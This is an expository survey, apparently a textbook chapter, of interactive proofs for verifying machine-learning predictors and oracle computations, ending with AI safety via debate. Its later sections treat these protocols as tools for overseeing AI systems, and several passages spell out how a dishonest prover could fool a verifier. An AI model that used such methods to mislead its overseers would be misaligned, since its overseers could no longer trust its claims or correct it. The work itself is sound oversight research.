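A company offers a forester a program that predicts from a photograph whether a tree is infected. It costs a million dollars and classifies 80% of trees correctly. Shafer (2026), who uses a similar example in the lecture *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, asks whether the buyer should accept. The forester can check the 80% herself, but she also needs to know how well other programs could do. The company has done a good job if no other program could get above 81%, but not if a student could train one that is right 95% of the time.

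The company could use a protocol for delegating computation to prove that it ran its training program correctly. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) explains why this is not enough. The company may have trained on unrepresentative photographs, and even a training program that runs correctly can get stuck on a poor predictor. Delegation also assumes an input that both parties know, whereas the buyer doesn't know the distribution of trees and can only sample from it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore proposed proofs about the predictor's quality, whatever program produced it. They called this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from random examples.

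### The definition

Let D be a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is a photograph of a tree and y is 1 if the tree is infected and 0 if not. The error of a predictor h is

L(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Fix a class H of predictors, for instance all neural networks of a certain size, and let opt be the lowest error that predictors in H can achieve. The verifier draws examples from D, talks to the prover, and finally either outputs a predictor or rejects. For every distribution D and all positive ε and δ, two conditions have to hold:

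- *Completeness*: with the honest prover, she outputs a predictor with error at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- *Soundness*: whatever the prover does, she either rejects or outputs a predictor with error at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The guarantee is relative to the best predictor in H, so a predictor that is wrong about 43% of trees can pass if the best one is wrong about 42%. Goldwasser and colleagues also require both parties to be efficient. A protocol is only useful if the verifier needs fewer examples than she would need to train a predictor herself, or examples that are easier to obtain.

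L(h) is easy to measure for one given predictor because it is a proportion like those that Couteau and colleagues audit. If the error is 15%, about 1,200 random trees are enough to measure it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the predictor is.

Opt is harder to check because it depends on every predictor in the class. A rich class contains predictors that fit a small sample by luck. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that the class can label in all 2^d possible ways. However those d examples are labeled, even by coin tosses, some predictor in the class fits them perfectly. A learner needs on the order of d/ε² examples before every predictor's error on the sample is within ε of its true error.

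If the verifier already knows that opt is zero, she can accept any predictor whose measured error is well below ε. This takes at most on the order of 1/ε² examples, while the number needed for learning grows with d. The research therefore concentrates on the *agnostic* case, where she assumes nothing about opt.

### Proving that nothing better exists

Suppose each photograph yields a yellowing score from 0 to 100, and each predictor in H classifies a tree as infected if its score is at or above some cut-off. The prover claims that 15% of all trees are infected and score below 50, and that another 15% are healthy and score 50 or more. If this is true, every cut-off has an error of at least 15%, because a cut-off of 50 or more misses all the infected trees below 50, and a lower cut-off wrongly classifies all the healthy trees at 50 and above as infected. The verifier can estimate the two shares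 from a few random trees without checking any other cut-off.

Goldwasser and colleagues call such a message a certificate of loss. The cut-off at 50 makes both kinds of mistake and has an error of 30%, so this certificate proves only that the cut-off's error is at most twice the lowest possible.

If each of d species has its own cut-off, the prover sends d certificates. The verifier can check them with about √d examples by testing whether the mistakes are spread over the species as the prover claims, which is a case of the identity testing described in the previous section. A learner needs about d examples, even if she also accepts twice the lowest error. Without a prover, even finding out whether opt is high or low takes about d examples, so the saving comes from the prover's help.

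Goldwasser and colleagues, however, constructed classes for which the verifier needs about as many examples as a learner, apart from a logarithmic factor. In the hard case, every tree is infected, but each predictor in the class wrongly labels half of the possible photographs healthy. The best predictor is the one whose mislabeled photographs come up least often, so the verifier has to learn which photographs are rare. This result applies only if she must output a predictor from the class. Otherwise, she could output one that labels every tree infected.

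*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026; first presented in 2023) proves a weaker bound that holds for every class. The verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, even if the prover knows the whole distribution and the verifier may output any predictor. A prover can therefore reduce the dependence on d to a square root at best.

The bound comes from two forests that are hard to tell apart. Both contain d equally common kinds of tree, which the class can label in every possible way. In one forest, a fair coin toss decides the condition of each tree, so opt is 1/2. In the other, each kind is infected with probability either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε, so opt is 1/2 − ε. The verifier doesn't know which probability applies to which kind, so she can only check whether two trees of the same kind have the same condition more often than chance. In the second forest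 they match with probability 1/2 + 2ε², and detecting this excess takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs. A sample of s trees contains about s²/2d pairs of the same kind, so s must be on the order of √d/ε². The prover can't help, for the same reason as with claims of uniformity in the previous section.

For one natural class, Mutreja and Shafer gave a protocol that achieves the √d. Predictors in this class label a tree infected if its score lies in any of d intervals. The prover divides the range of scores into about d/ε short pieces, each containing the same share of trees, and gives the verifier a table of how common infected and healthy trees are in each piece. The verifier tests the table against about √d/ε^2.5 examples of her own. If it passes, she can use it to find a nearly best set of intervals. The honest prover needs far more examples, on the order of d²/ε⁴ + d/ε³.

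Mutreja and Shafer also defined a version in which the predictor only has to be nearly as good, on average, as the output of a particular algorithm. This suits a buyer who wants to compare the company's predictor with the output of a standard training program, since many such programs have no guarantee of how their output compares with the best predictor in a class.

### Testing only the differences that matter

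The prover's table can be wrong in ways that make no difference to the verifier's choice of predictor. In July 2026, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, showed how to test only for errors that do make a difference. For a class F of yes-or-no tests, they define the *fooling distance* between two distributions P and Q as

dist_F(P, Q) = the largest value of |Pr_P[f = 1] − Pr_Q[f = 1]| over all f in F.

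If F contains every possible test, this is the total variation distance. With a smaller class, the distance can be small even if P and Q differ greatly in ways that no test in F detects.

For PAC verification, the useful tests check whether a predictor h mislabels an example, with one test for each h in the class H. The probability that h mislabels a random example is its error. The prover sends a predictor and a full description D′ of the distribution, and the verifier uses her examples to test whether D′ is close to the real distribution in fooling distance. If it is, every predictor in H has nearly the same error under both, so she can determine from D′ alone whether the proposed predictor is nearly the best. As in the previous section's committed-table protocol, a description that both parties hold replaces the unseen distribution.

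Bun and colleagues also proved a partial converse, which turns a verification protocol into a test of whether any predictor in the class can find a pattern in the labels. The verifier draws examples from an unknown distribution, and a simulated prover answers as if the labels were coin tosses. If they are, the verifier outputs a predictor whose error is about 1/2. If some predictor in the class does clearly better than that, soundness requires the verifier either to reject or to output a predictor with a lower error.

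For k intervals, this approach reduces the number of examples to the order of √k/ε², which matches the lower bound of Mutreja and Shafer. At ε = 5%, it reduces the number by a factor of about 4.5. The other new protocol covers predictors that use several scores and call a tree infected if it falls in one of k disjoint rectangles. With two scores, the verifier needs about k^(6/7)·log² k examples, multiplied by a large power of 1/ε, while a learner needs roughly k. For a million rectangles, k^(6/7) is about 139,000, but log² k is about 190, so the verifier needs more examples than a learner. If all constants were 1, the verifier would start to need fewer at about 10^24 rectangles. Bun and colleagues didn't try to keep the messages short, and their honest prover starts with a complete description of the distribution.

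### Hiding the trees whose condition is known

A different protocol needs only about 1/ε labelled examples, however rich the class is. It relies on unlabelled examples being easy to collect, as when a drone can photograph a whole forest but somebody has to walk to a tree to diagnose it. It also assumes that each example has one correct label. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues give the protocol in full in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), building on an idea from Goldwasser and colleagues.

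Let ε be 5% and δ be 10%. The number of labelled examples is (8/ε)·ln(2/δ), which is 480. The total number of examples must be on the order of d/ε², as for a learner. If d is 250 and we ignore constants, that is 100,000. The protocol then goes as follows:

1. The verifier collects photographs of 100,000 random trees and visits 480 of these trees to record their condition. She shuffles the photographs and sends them all to the prover without any labels.
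2. The prover returns a label for every photograph, along with a predictor h from the class.
3. She compares his labels with her own records for the 480 trees, and rejects if any of them differ.
4. Both parties now have the same table of 100,000 photographs and labels. The prover claims that the error of h on this table is within ε/4 of the lowest error in the class. He proves it with the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for delegating circuits.
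5. If the proof succeeds, she outputs h.

The circuit in step 4 applies every predictor in the class to every photograph, counts how often each one agrees with the labels, and compares the highest count with h's count. The circuit is very large but shallow, which suits this protocol. The verifier can do the last check because she has every row of the table.

Her random draws have thus become a fixed shared input. The prover wrote nearly all of its labels, just as he wrote the string of a million zeros in the first section, but now he doesn't know which ones she can check. If he falsifies more than ε/8 of them, or 625 labels, she catches him with probability at least 95%. If he falsifies fewer, the error of any predictor on the table changes by at most 0.625 percentage points. The allowances add up to exactly ε:

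| What may separate h from the best predictor | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| False labels that make h look better | 0.625 |
| Tolerance in the proof | 1.25 |
| False labels that make the best predictor look worse | 0.625 |
| Luck of the sample, for h | 1.25 |
| Luck of the sample, for the best predictor | 1.25 |
| Total | 5 |

This doesn't contradict the lower bound of √d/ε², because in the hard forests used to prove that bound, x doesn't determine the label. If x were only a tree's species and height, some trees with the same x would be infected and others healthy. Even an honest prover couldn't tell which label the verifier had recorded, and the comparison in step 3 would fail. So x has to either identify the tree well enough for the prover to go and examine it, or contain enough information to determine whether the tree is infected.

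The main obstacle is the amount of computation the honest prover must do. A class with VC dimension 250 contains at least 2^250 predictors, and no computer could run them all. Gur and colleagues present the protocol partly to show that PAC verification becomes too easy if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power.

In the earlier version by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover only supplies the labels. The verifier checks the labels she knows, then runs a learning algorithm on the table herself. This version needs just as few labelled examples and is practical whenever the class has a fast learning algorithm that finds the predictor with the fewest mistakes on a table. Such an algorithm tolerates a few false labels. If she has no time to run it, she could ask the prover to run it and prove that he did so correctly.

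Another variant needs no interaction between the prover and the verifier. A public random string selects the photographs, and the prover publishes all the labels. Anyone who can choose which trees to visit can later check a few hundred of the labels.

Hidden examples also help when the prover has to answer questions about particular cases. Suppose n yes-or-no features describe each tree, all combinations are equally common, and the class consists of rules that use only k of the features. Gur and colleagues start from a protocol in which the verifier asks for the labels of many chosen combinations. In their version, she asks the prover these questions and hides among them one random example whose label she already knows. Each question on its own looks uniformly random, so he can't tell which one is the check. If she asks Q questions and he lies about one, she catches him with probability 1/Q,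 so she repeats the exchange about Q times. She needs about 2^k examples times a power of k/ε, regardless of n. The honest prover is as efficient as the learning algorithm he uses.

### If the prover knows the examples

Suppose the forester photographed her 480 trees from the ground and all the others from a drone. The prover can then see which labels she will check. He gets those right and labels the other 99,520 trees healthy, to match his predictor, which calls every tree healthy. If 40% of the trees are infected, this predictor is wrong on roughly 192 rows of the table, or 0.2%. The proof in step 4 correctly shows that no predictor does much better on the table.

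She can still find that the predictor is wrong about 192 of her 480 trees. If the trees are random and he chose the predictor before learning which ones they were, this gives a fair estimate of its error. But she no longer has any evidence about the best predictor in the class. If he chose the predictor afterwards, even the estimate may be useless, since a rich enough class contains predictors that are right about those 480 trees and wrong about most others.

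A biased choice of trees can have the same effect. If she visits only trees near a road, and the photographs show where each tree stands, the prover can lie about the rest of the forest without being caught. To get a guarantee for the roadside trees, she would have to run the proof on their rows alone. If the company supplies the examples along with their labels, she is no better off than the data buyer in the previous section whose seller chose the records.

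### If some labels are wrong

Suppose the forester misdiagnoses 1% of trees and an honest prover makes no mistakes. Her records for 480 trees then contain about five errors and have only a 0.8% chance of containing none, so she will almost certainly reject the honest prover. She could allow a few mismatches, but that gives a dishonest prover room to lie, as in the case of the two foresters who disagree.

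If both parties make the same mistakes, for example because they follow the same faulty handbook, those mistakes cause no mismatches. The guarantee then applies to predicting the handbook's diagnosis. Let η be the share of trees that the handbook gets wrong. Any predictor's error against the true conditions differs from its error against the handbook by at most η, so the accepted predictor is within ε + 2η of the best at predicting actual infection.

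The factor of two can occur. Suppose 3% of the trees are at an early stage of infection that is classified as healthy in the handbook. Measured against the handbook's labels, the error of a predictor that recognises this stage is three percentage points too high, and the error of one that misses it is three points too low. With ε at 5%, the forester might buy a predictor whose true error is 11 points higher than that of the best one.

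Random mistakes in the diagnoses do less damage. If each diagnosis has a 10% chance of being wrong, whatever the tree looks like, a predictor with true error L has a measured error of 0.1 + 0.8·L. The ranking of the predictors stays the same, and a measured gap of five points between two predictors corresponds to a true gap of 6.25 points.

In practice, the company may have better diagnoses than the forester, for example from laboratory tests. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a prover with better data can efficiently help a verifier whose own labels are less reliable.

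### If the forest changes

The guarantee holds for the distribution from which the verifier drew her examples. Suppose that forest was 90% oak and 10% pine, and she later uses the predictor in a forest with equal numbers of each:

| | Error on oaks | Error on pines | Error in the first forest | Error in the second forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 27.5% |
| Predictor B | 12% | 10% | 11.8% | 11% |

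If A and B are the only predictors in the class, A is the best in the first forest, so its certificate is justified there. In the second forest, A's error is 16.5 points higher than B's.

In general, if moving to the new forest changes the error of each predictor in the class by at most τ, the certified predictor's error there is within ε + 2τ of the lowest in the class. The smallest such τ is the fooling distance for tests that check whether a predictor h in the class mislabels an example. It can be much smaller than the total variation distance, for example if the new forest has a different mix of species but each predictor is equally accurate on all of them. Here A's error changes by 18 points, so with ε at 5% the bound is 41 points, which is too large to be useful.

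Photographs from the new forest can show that the mix of species has changed. Bun and colleagues discuss methods that use labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled ones from the new, and produce either a predictor suited to the new distribution or no predictor. But photographs alone cannot show that the disease now looks different. If trees infected with a new strain stay green, the same photographs will now have different labels, and somebody has to examine trees again. The forester could measure the old predictor's new error with a sample as small as before. To find out whether a better predictor now exists, she would have to repeat the whole protocol with a prover who has examined the trees since the new strain arrived.

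## Computations that consult an oracle, with one prover

The claims so far concerned a single feature of the data, such as a count, a distribution or the error of a predictor. Many inquiries are longer. Somebody looks at the world, works something out, and only then knows where to look next. Suppose a forest service decides whether to close a forest to visitors by running a fixed program:

1. The program requests the condition of 100 trees in each of 50 plots.
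2. It selects the 25 plots with the most infected trees and requests the condition of 200 more trees in each.
3. It recommends closure if at least half of the 5,000 trees in step 2 are infected.

A full run of the program takes 10,000 visits to trees. A prover claims to have completed the run and reports the verdict. The verifier has the program and the map of the plots, but she wants to visit far fewer trees.

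Chen and colleagues model such a program as an oracle circuit, which has the usual "and", "or" and "not" gates, plus gates that send a question to an oracle and output its answer. The questions are *adaptive* if some of them depend on earlier answers, as the choice of trees in step 2 does. The shared input is now the program and its starting data. Both parties can consult the oracle, but neither has its answers in advance.

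### The theorem that fails with an oracle

The general theorem about interactive proofs from around 1990 has the short name IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. The equation combines two statements:

- *Every problem in IP is in PSPACE.* A computer can work through all possible conversations one at a time, taking the best reply whenever it is the prover's turn and the average over the coin tosses whenever it is the verifier's. This gives the highest probability with which any prover could win acceptance.
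- *Every problem in PSPACE is in IP.* Adi Shamir proved this shortly after Lund and his colleagues devised the sum-check protocol, and his proof builds on theirs.

A result relativizes if it still holds when all parties and the computation itself can consult any given oracle. The inclusion of IP in PSPACE relativizes because the polynomial-space machine can consult the oracle whenever the verifier would. The inclusion of PSPACE in IP does not relativize, since Fortnow and Sipser constructed an oracle for which it fails. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) later showed that it fails for almost all oracles.

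Their proof uses a random oracle, which has a yes-or-no answer to every question, each chosen by a fair coin toss. Suppose coin tosses also decide which trees in a forest are infected, and the prover claims that the number of infected trees is odd. A computer with very little memory can check this by visiting every tree and keeping one bit. As in the earlier counting argument, if the verifier makes at most 400 visits, there is one tree that she hardly ever visits in almost any forest. Changing whether that tree is infected makes an odd number even, and the prover can still send the same messages. If she accepts the true claim with probability above 2/3, she therefore also accepts the false one with probability well above 1/3. Among pairs of forests that differ only in that tree, she fails in at least one forest of almost every pair, and so in at least nearly half of all forests.

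A protocol has to work for forests of every size, and each larger size brings another chance of failure. The probability that a given verifier succeeds at all sizes is therefore zero. All possible verifiers can be numbered in a list, so for almost every oracle, none of them succeeds at every size.

Charles Bennett and John Gill had conjectured that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without an oracle. IP = PSPACE is a counterexample, so the failure with an oracle is no argument against delegating ordinary computations. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call coherence. Each step of an ordinary computation depends on only a few symbols, so a short formula can describe the whole run, and the parties can turn that formula into a polynomial. An oracle's answer depends on the entire question at once, and there may be no short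 formula for it. A machine with polynomial memory can also ask the oracle exponentially many questions, while the verifier can ask only polynomially many in any one conversation.

With any oracle, a single prover can still give the verifier some chance of catching a wrong result. In a protocol that Chang and colleagues describe, the prover states what the program's memory looked like halfway through the run. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one half, the prover states the memory at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until one step is left. The verifier checks this step herself, calling the oracle if necessary. If the result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, but in a run of 2^20 steps, her chance of finding it may be as low as one in 2^20, or about one in a million.

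### How many questions a fragile computation needs

The parity argument compares a polynomial number of questions with an exponential number. Barbara and colleagues asked whether smaller savings are possible, with the verifier making substantially fewer than t oracle calls to check a computation that takes t steps. They proved that for a random oracle and every reasonable t, there is a computation for which the verifier cannot do this. The result covers protocols with many rounds and arguments, whose soundness covers only efficient provers. It holds even if the proof is much longer than t and the verifier has much more time than the computation takes.

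Their hard computation divides t of the oracle's answers into blocks and determines for each block whether the number of ones is odd. To cheat, the prover picks one tree at random and pretends that its condition is the opposite of what it is. He claims the result that would then be correct, and runs the honest prover's program, giving it the false answer whenever it consults the oracle about that tree. The messages are exactly those an honest prover would send from the forest he is pretending to be in. The verifier can notice the difference only if she visits the one tree. If she makes v visits, the probability of this is at most v/t, so

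Pr[V accepts the false claim] ≥ Pr[V accepts a true claim] − v/t.

For acceptance probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, v must be at least t/3.

The earlier bound on chosen queries had the same form. Here the cheating prover also succeeds against arguments, because he needs little more time than the honest prover. Earlier impossibility proofs used rare oracles picked for the purpose, but an argument can fail on rare oracles and still be sound on average. Barbara and colleagues avoid this problem because changing one random answer of a random oracle gives another random oracle, so the cheating prover succeeds in typical forests.

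They also proved a lower limit on the length of proofs that something exists. A short message can direct the verifier to only a limited number of places. Suppose the claim is that at least one tree is infected. The prover may send ten bits, and the verifier, who tosses no coins, then visits 50 trees. The 1,024 possible messages can lead her to at most 51,200 trees in total. If the only infected tree is elsewhere, even an honest prover can't convince her. In the hard case that Barbara and colleagues construct, describing what exists takes t bits, and no argument can be substantially shorter, even if the verifier makes far more than t oracle calls.

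### Oracles that allow short proofs

Changing a single answer works only if the oracle's answers have nothing to do with each other. For three other kinds of oracle, cryptographers have constructed short arguments about computations that consult them:

- A *signed* random oracle attaches a signature to each answer. The prover can pass on the signed answers, and the verifier checks the signatures instead of asking the questions again.
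- A *low-degree* random oracle is a random polynomial of low degree that anybody can query at any point of a finite field. Two such polynomials differ almost everywhere, so a false answer cannot stay hidden in one place.
- An *arithmetized* random oracle is an idealised version of a hash function that somebody has rewritten as polynomial arithmetic.

All three constructions are sound only against provers with limited computing power. For the low-degree and arithmetized oracles, Barbara and colleagues note that nobody knows whether soundness against all provers is possible.

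Being able to query extra points can help a great deal. In *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*, Chen, Chiesa and Spooner give the example of an oracle with one extra point, where the answer is the sum of the answers at all the other points. A single query there replaces a full count. The low-degree extension also has such a point. The four-tree forest in the section on sum-check had the extension X(a,b) = 1 − b + ab, modulo 101. Since 2·51 = 102, which equals 1 modulo 101, the number 51 is one half in this arithmetic. At the point (51,51) all four trees have the same weight, one quarter, so the value there, 26, is a quarter of the count. Multiplying by 4 gives 104, which equals 3 modulo 101, the number of infected trees. A verifier who could query the extension at this point would not need a prover to count them.

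For any oracle, every problem in PSPACE again has an interactive proof if the computation uses only the oracle's original answers but the verifier may query a low-degree extension of them.

### A rule of thumb in AI safety

In work on AI safety, the oracle often stands for a person. Researchers can put questions to a person, but they have no circuit for human judgment and cannot evaluate it at a field point. The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute therefore proposed in 2025 that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Chen and colleagues quote this heuristic.

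This test is a rule of thumb. It has no precise definition of which results fail, and someone may yet find a useful exception. It does not apply where an ordinary program can do the checking, as with the self-proving models in the first section. A result that passes the test may still be useless. An oracle available to both parties can represent human judgment and its limits, but it leaves out what the AI systems cannot work out.

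Barbara and colleagues' theorem rules out an efficient proof system of this kind for all computations. One response is to add a second, opposing prover. Chen and colleagues instead keep a single prover and restrict either the computation or the oracle.

### Spot checks on a program that tolerates errors

A program is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Chen and colleagues consider this a natural requirement when people supply the answers. People make mistakes, and a verdict that a few mistakes can reverse is not very reliable.

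If questions are adaptive, a wrong answer can change which questions follow, but the definition counts only the wrong answers. For example, a false report in step 1 of the forest service's program counts once even if it changes the plot used in step 2, as long as the later answers are correct for the trees in that plot. A robust program must therefore tolerate both the wrong answers and the changes they cause in later questions.

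With ε at 2%, the forest service's program must withstand 200 wrong answers. Suppose that no plot has more than 80 infected trees among the 200 that step 2 would examine. Then step 2 examines at most 2,000 infected trees, whichever 25 plots the program selects. Even with 200 false reports, the program counts at most 2,200, which is below the 2,500 needed for closure, so the verdict that the forest can stay open is robust.

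For robust programs, Chen and colleagues give an argument that works as follows:

1. The verifier chooses a hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover runs the program, visiting all 10,000 trees. He writes down every question with its answer, hashes the list into a tree, and sends the top code as a commitment.
3. He uses Kilian's 1992 protocol to prove that he knows a list that fits the commitment and that the program, when it receives the answers on the list, asks exactly the questions on the list and reaches the claimed verdict. Neither party needs the oracle for this, since the list contains all the answers.
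4. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions, which is 100 for ε = 2%. The prover opens them, and she checks each answer with her own oracle call, here a visit to the tree.
5. She rejects if any check fails.

If at most 2% of the answers are false, robustness guarantees that the verdict is still right. If more than 2% are false, the probability that all 100 visits miss them is at most 0.98^100, about 0.133 (the general bound is 1/e², about 0.135). The verifier needs 342 visits to reduce this probability to at most one in a thousand. These numbers stay the same if the program makes ten million oracle calls instead of 10,000.

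In this forest, a prover who wanted closure would have to falsify at least 500 answers, or 5%. His chance of escaping detection in 100 visits would be 0.6%.

The cryptography in this protocol saves the verifier reading and computing time, but it doesn't reduce the number of visits. As with the table of species probabilities, the prover could instead send the whole list, which is about 26 kilobytes here, and the verifier could run the program on it. The guarantee would then hold against any prover. The commitment becomes worthwhile when the list is too long to send or the program takes too long to run.

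### When later questions depend on earlier answers

Chen and colleagues also wanted soundness against all provers without the verifier having to read the whole list of questions and answers. They use a proof of proximity, with that list as the long string. The verifier in such a proof must be able to look up a few entries reliably, but here only the prover has the list, so she asks him for the entries and checks them. She can check an answer with one oracle call, but she also has to know that the program would have sent the oracle that question.

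If the questions are not adaptive, each one depends only on the shared input, and the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum can prove that it is the right question. In the forest service's program, the trees in step 2 depend on 5,000 earlier answers that the verifier does not have. A second proof of proximity can show only that *some* list of answers close to the true one leads to these trees. Unlike the final verdict, the choice of plots is not robust. If two plots are nearly tied for 25th place, a single changed answer decides which of them the program selects. The prover could therefore use one version of the early answers for some of her questions and another version for others.

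To prevent this, the prover starts by sending a checksum of each level of the list. A level consists of questions that depend only on answers from earlier levels. No two different lists that are close to the same list have the same checksum, so at most one nearby list can match it. Unlike a hash code, a checksum gives this guarantee even against provers with unlimited computing power, but it is longer and works only for lists that are close to each other. The verifier then works backwards from the verdict, using a new proof of proximity for each level, until she reaches questions that depend only on the shared input.

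### One question to a low-degree oracle

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, the program doesn't need to be robust and the verifier needs only one oracle call. The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F. G gives the program's questions and F gives the answers, so G(0) is one question, G(1) is the next, and so on. An honest prover chooses F so that F(z) equals the oracle's value at G(z) for every z in the field.

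In the four-tree example, suppose a program asks about tree (0,1) and then tree (1,0). The prover can use G(z) = (z, 1 − z), which passes through both points. Substituting this into X(a,b) = 1 − b + ab gives F(z) = 2z − z². F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1 are the right answers, because tree (0,1) is healthy and tree (1,0) is infected. The prover commits to G and F and proves that the program reaches the claimed verdict with these questions and answers.

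The verifier then picks a random number, say 5. The prover opens G(5) = (5, −4), which is (5, 97) modulo 101, and F(5) = −15, which is 86. The verifier asks the oracle for its value at (5, 97), gets 86 and accepts.

A cheat who wants the program to treat tree (0,1) as infected could commit to F(z) = 1, which gives the answer 1 to both questions. At z = 5 his value is 1 instead of 86, so she rejects. He would escape only if her random number were 1. In general, a wrong F agrees with the right one at most at S·d points, where S is the number of questions and d is the degree of the oracle's polynomial. With 10,000 questions, degree 20 and a field of 2^61 − 1 elements, the chance that even one false answer goes undetected is less than one in 10^13.

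This adds work for the honest prover, who may need S·d oracle values to construct F (200,000 in this example), most of them at points the original program never queries.

This table compares the protocols of Chen and colleagues. The program makes ℓ oracle calls in d levels, and its circuit has depth D. The figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors, the length of a question and the overhead of extra security.

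| Setting | Adaptive questions | Verifier's oracle calls | Length of the conversation | Provers it is sound against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust program | No | 1/ε | εℓD + 1/ε | All |
| Robust program, with checksums | Yes | d/ε | d·(εℓD + 1/ε) | All |
| Robust program, with a hash tree | Yes | 1/ε | 1/ε | Those with limited computing power |
| Low-degree oracle, any program | Yes | 1 | Does not grow with ℓ | Those with limited computing power |

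### Which inquiries survive 2% wrong answers?

Chen and colleagues open their paper with the example of an AI model that drafts a long legal contract. A human expert could judge any passage, but having the expert read them all would cost too much, and every passage has to be correct. This inquiry is not robust, because if one of 500 passages is wrong, a single false answer about it changes the verdict from "faulty" to "correct". A verifier who has an expert read 100 random passages finds the faulty one only about one time in five. The protocol can establish that at most 2% of the passages are faulty, but that still allows ten faulty passages.

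Claims that a count exceeds a threshold tolerate false entries better. If the claim is that more than half the trees are infected, the verifier can demand a list that marks more than 52% as infected. The claim is then true as long as no more than 2% of the entries are false. However, an honest prover fails when the real share is between 50% and 52%.

A search is usually fragile when each answer determines the next step. Suppose an investigator traces an outbreak to its source by asking at each infected tree which neighbour infected it. In a chain of 200 trees, one wrong answer near the start can lead to a different source. Hartmanis and colleagues quote a complaint by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis that computation is "an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object", since changing one state can reverse its result. The designer of an inquiry therefore usually has to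 build in robustness.

Chen and colleagues suggest doing this with redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That works well against random mistakes. If each of three readers independently misjudges a passage 2% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time.

But a lying prover can concentrate his false answers. Suppose 101 readers judge each of the 500 passages, giving 50,500 answers. Two per cent of these is 1,010, and 51 false answers are enough to reverse the majority on one passage. More readers don't help, because both numbers grow in proportion. If one wrong majority can reverse the verdict, this kind of repetition makes the inquiry 2%-robust only if it has fewer than 25 questions, which is few enough for the verifier to put them all to the oracle herself. A better form of redundancy may exist, but Chen and colleagues leave open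 the problem of finding a theory of when redundancy makes a task robust.

The human error that makes robustness desirable also causes trouble in step 5 of the hash-tree protocol, where the verifier rejects at the first mismatch. If her forester and an honest prover's forester disagree about 1% of trees, she will reject that prover within 100 visits 63% of the time. To avoid this, she can tolerate some mismatches and make more visits, as in the protocol of Couteau and colleagues.

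The protocols also require a written program. The verifier must know which questions the inquiry should include and how the answers determine the verdict, even if she lacks the resources to carry it out. Much expert work has no such description. Chen and colleagues list this case among their open problems, along with the question of which realistic tasks are robust.

### Who could answer at a field point?

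The low-degree protocol makes its single call at a point such as (5,97), where there is no tree, as at the end of sum-check. Similarly, an expert on contracts can't judge a passage whose number is a random field element. Chen and colleagues require that the parties be able to query the polynomial at any field point.

A database owner could provide such access. Chen and colleagues point out that any database has a low-degree extension and give the web as an example. For the forest, the owner would need the complete table and could not be the prover, because the verifier relies on the owner's arithmetic. For the web, somebody would first have to fix one snapshot of all the pages. As with a committed table, the proof would concern only the records.

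Chen, Chiesa and Spooner suggest that a trusted party or a hardware token could provide a *random* low-degree oracle. Either could make up the values as questions arrive, keeping them consistent with some random polynomial. Cryptographers can use such an oracle because its values don't have to describe anything. An oracle about a forest has to describe the trees, and somebody who had not examined the trees could invent a consistent polynomial that was wrong about every one.

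The remaining possibility is that the world has a simple structure. Suppose the twenty bits that identify a tree record features such as its species and soil, and its condition is a polynomial of degree two in these bits. Such a polynomial has only 211 coefficients, so the verifier could work out its value at every field point by visiting 211 suitable trees. She would then know the condition of every tree and could run the program without any more visits. But a single tree that breaks this rule raises the degree to 20, and she could no longer calculate the value at a random field point without finding that tree. Chen and colleagues regard their protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. A protocol for real data of this kind would have to tolerate such exceptions.

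## Debate between two provers before a judge who can consult an oracle

A verifier can also question two competing provers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems, the debaters, argue about a question before a human judge, who acts as the verifier and decides who wins. The debate is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's argument.

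Suppose 209,715 trees are infected, and one debater, Alice, claims 209,714. Her opponent, Bob, has also surveyed the forest. Alice must state how many infected trees are in each half of the forest, and the judge checks that the two numbers add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and Bob identifies one that is. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After twenty rounds she has made a false claim about a single tree, and the judge visits it. If her total had been right, she could have answered truthfully throughout, and Bob could only have led the judge to a tree she had described correctly.

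In the similar splitting method for checking a proportion, the verifier followed a tree she had secretly picked at random. A random pick would expose a single false entry only once in 1,048,576 runs on average. In the debate, Bob knows where the false entry is, so one visit always exposes it.

### From one tree to any computation

The same method works for a long computation. The single-prover protocol of Chang and colleagues repeatedly halves the run of a program and uses a coin toss to pick which half to examine, so the verifier has little chance of reaching the error. In a debate, Bob picks the half each time, and the judge checks the one remaining step, asking the oracle if necessary.

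A program with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps, but the halving takes only polynomially many rounds. Two debaters with unlimited computing power can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE before a polynomial-time judge. They cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE, for the same reason that a single prover cannot. Both parts of this argument still hold when everyone can consult the same oracle, whatever it is. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had proved an equivalent theorem in different terms in 1981.

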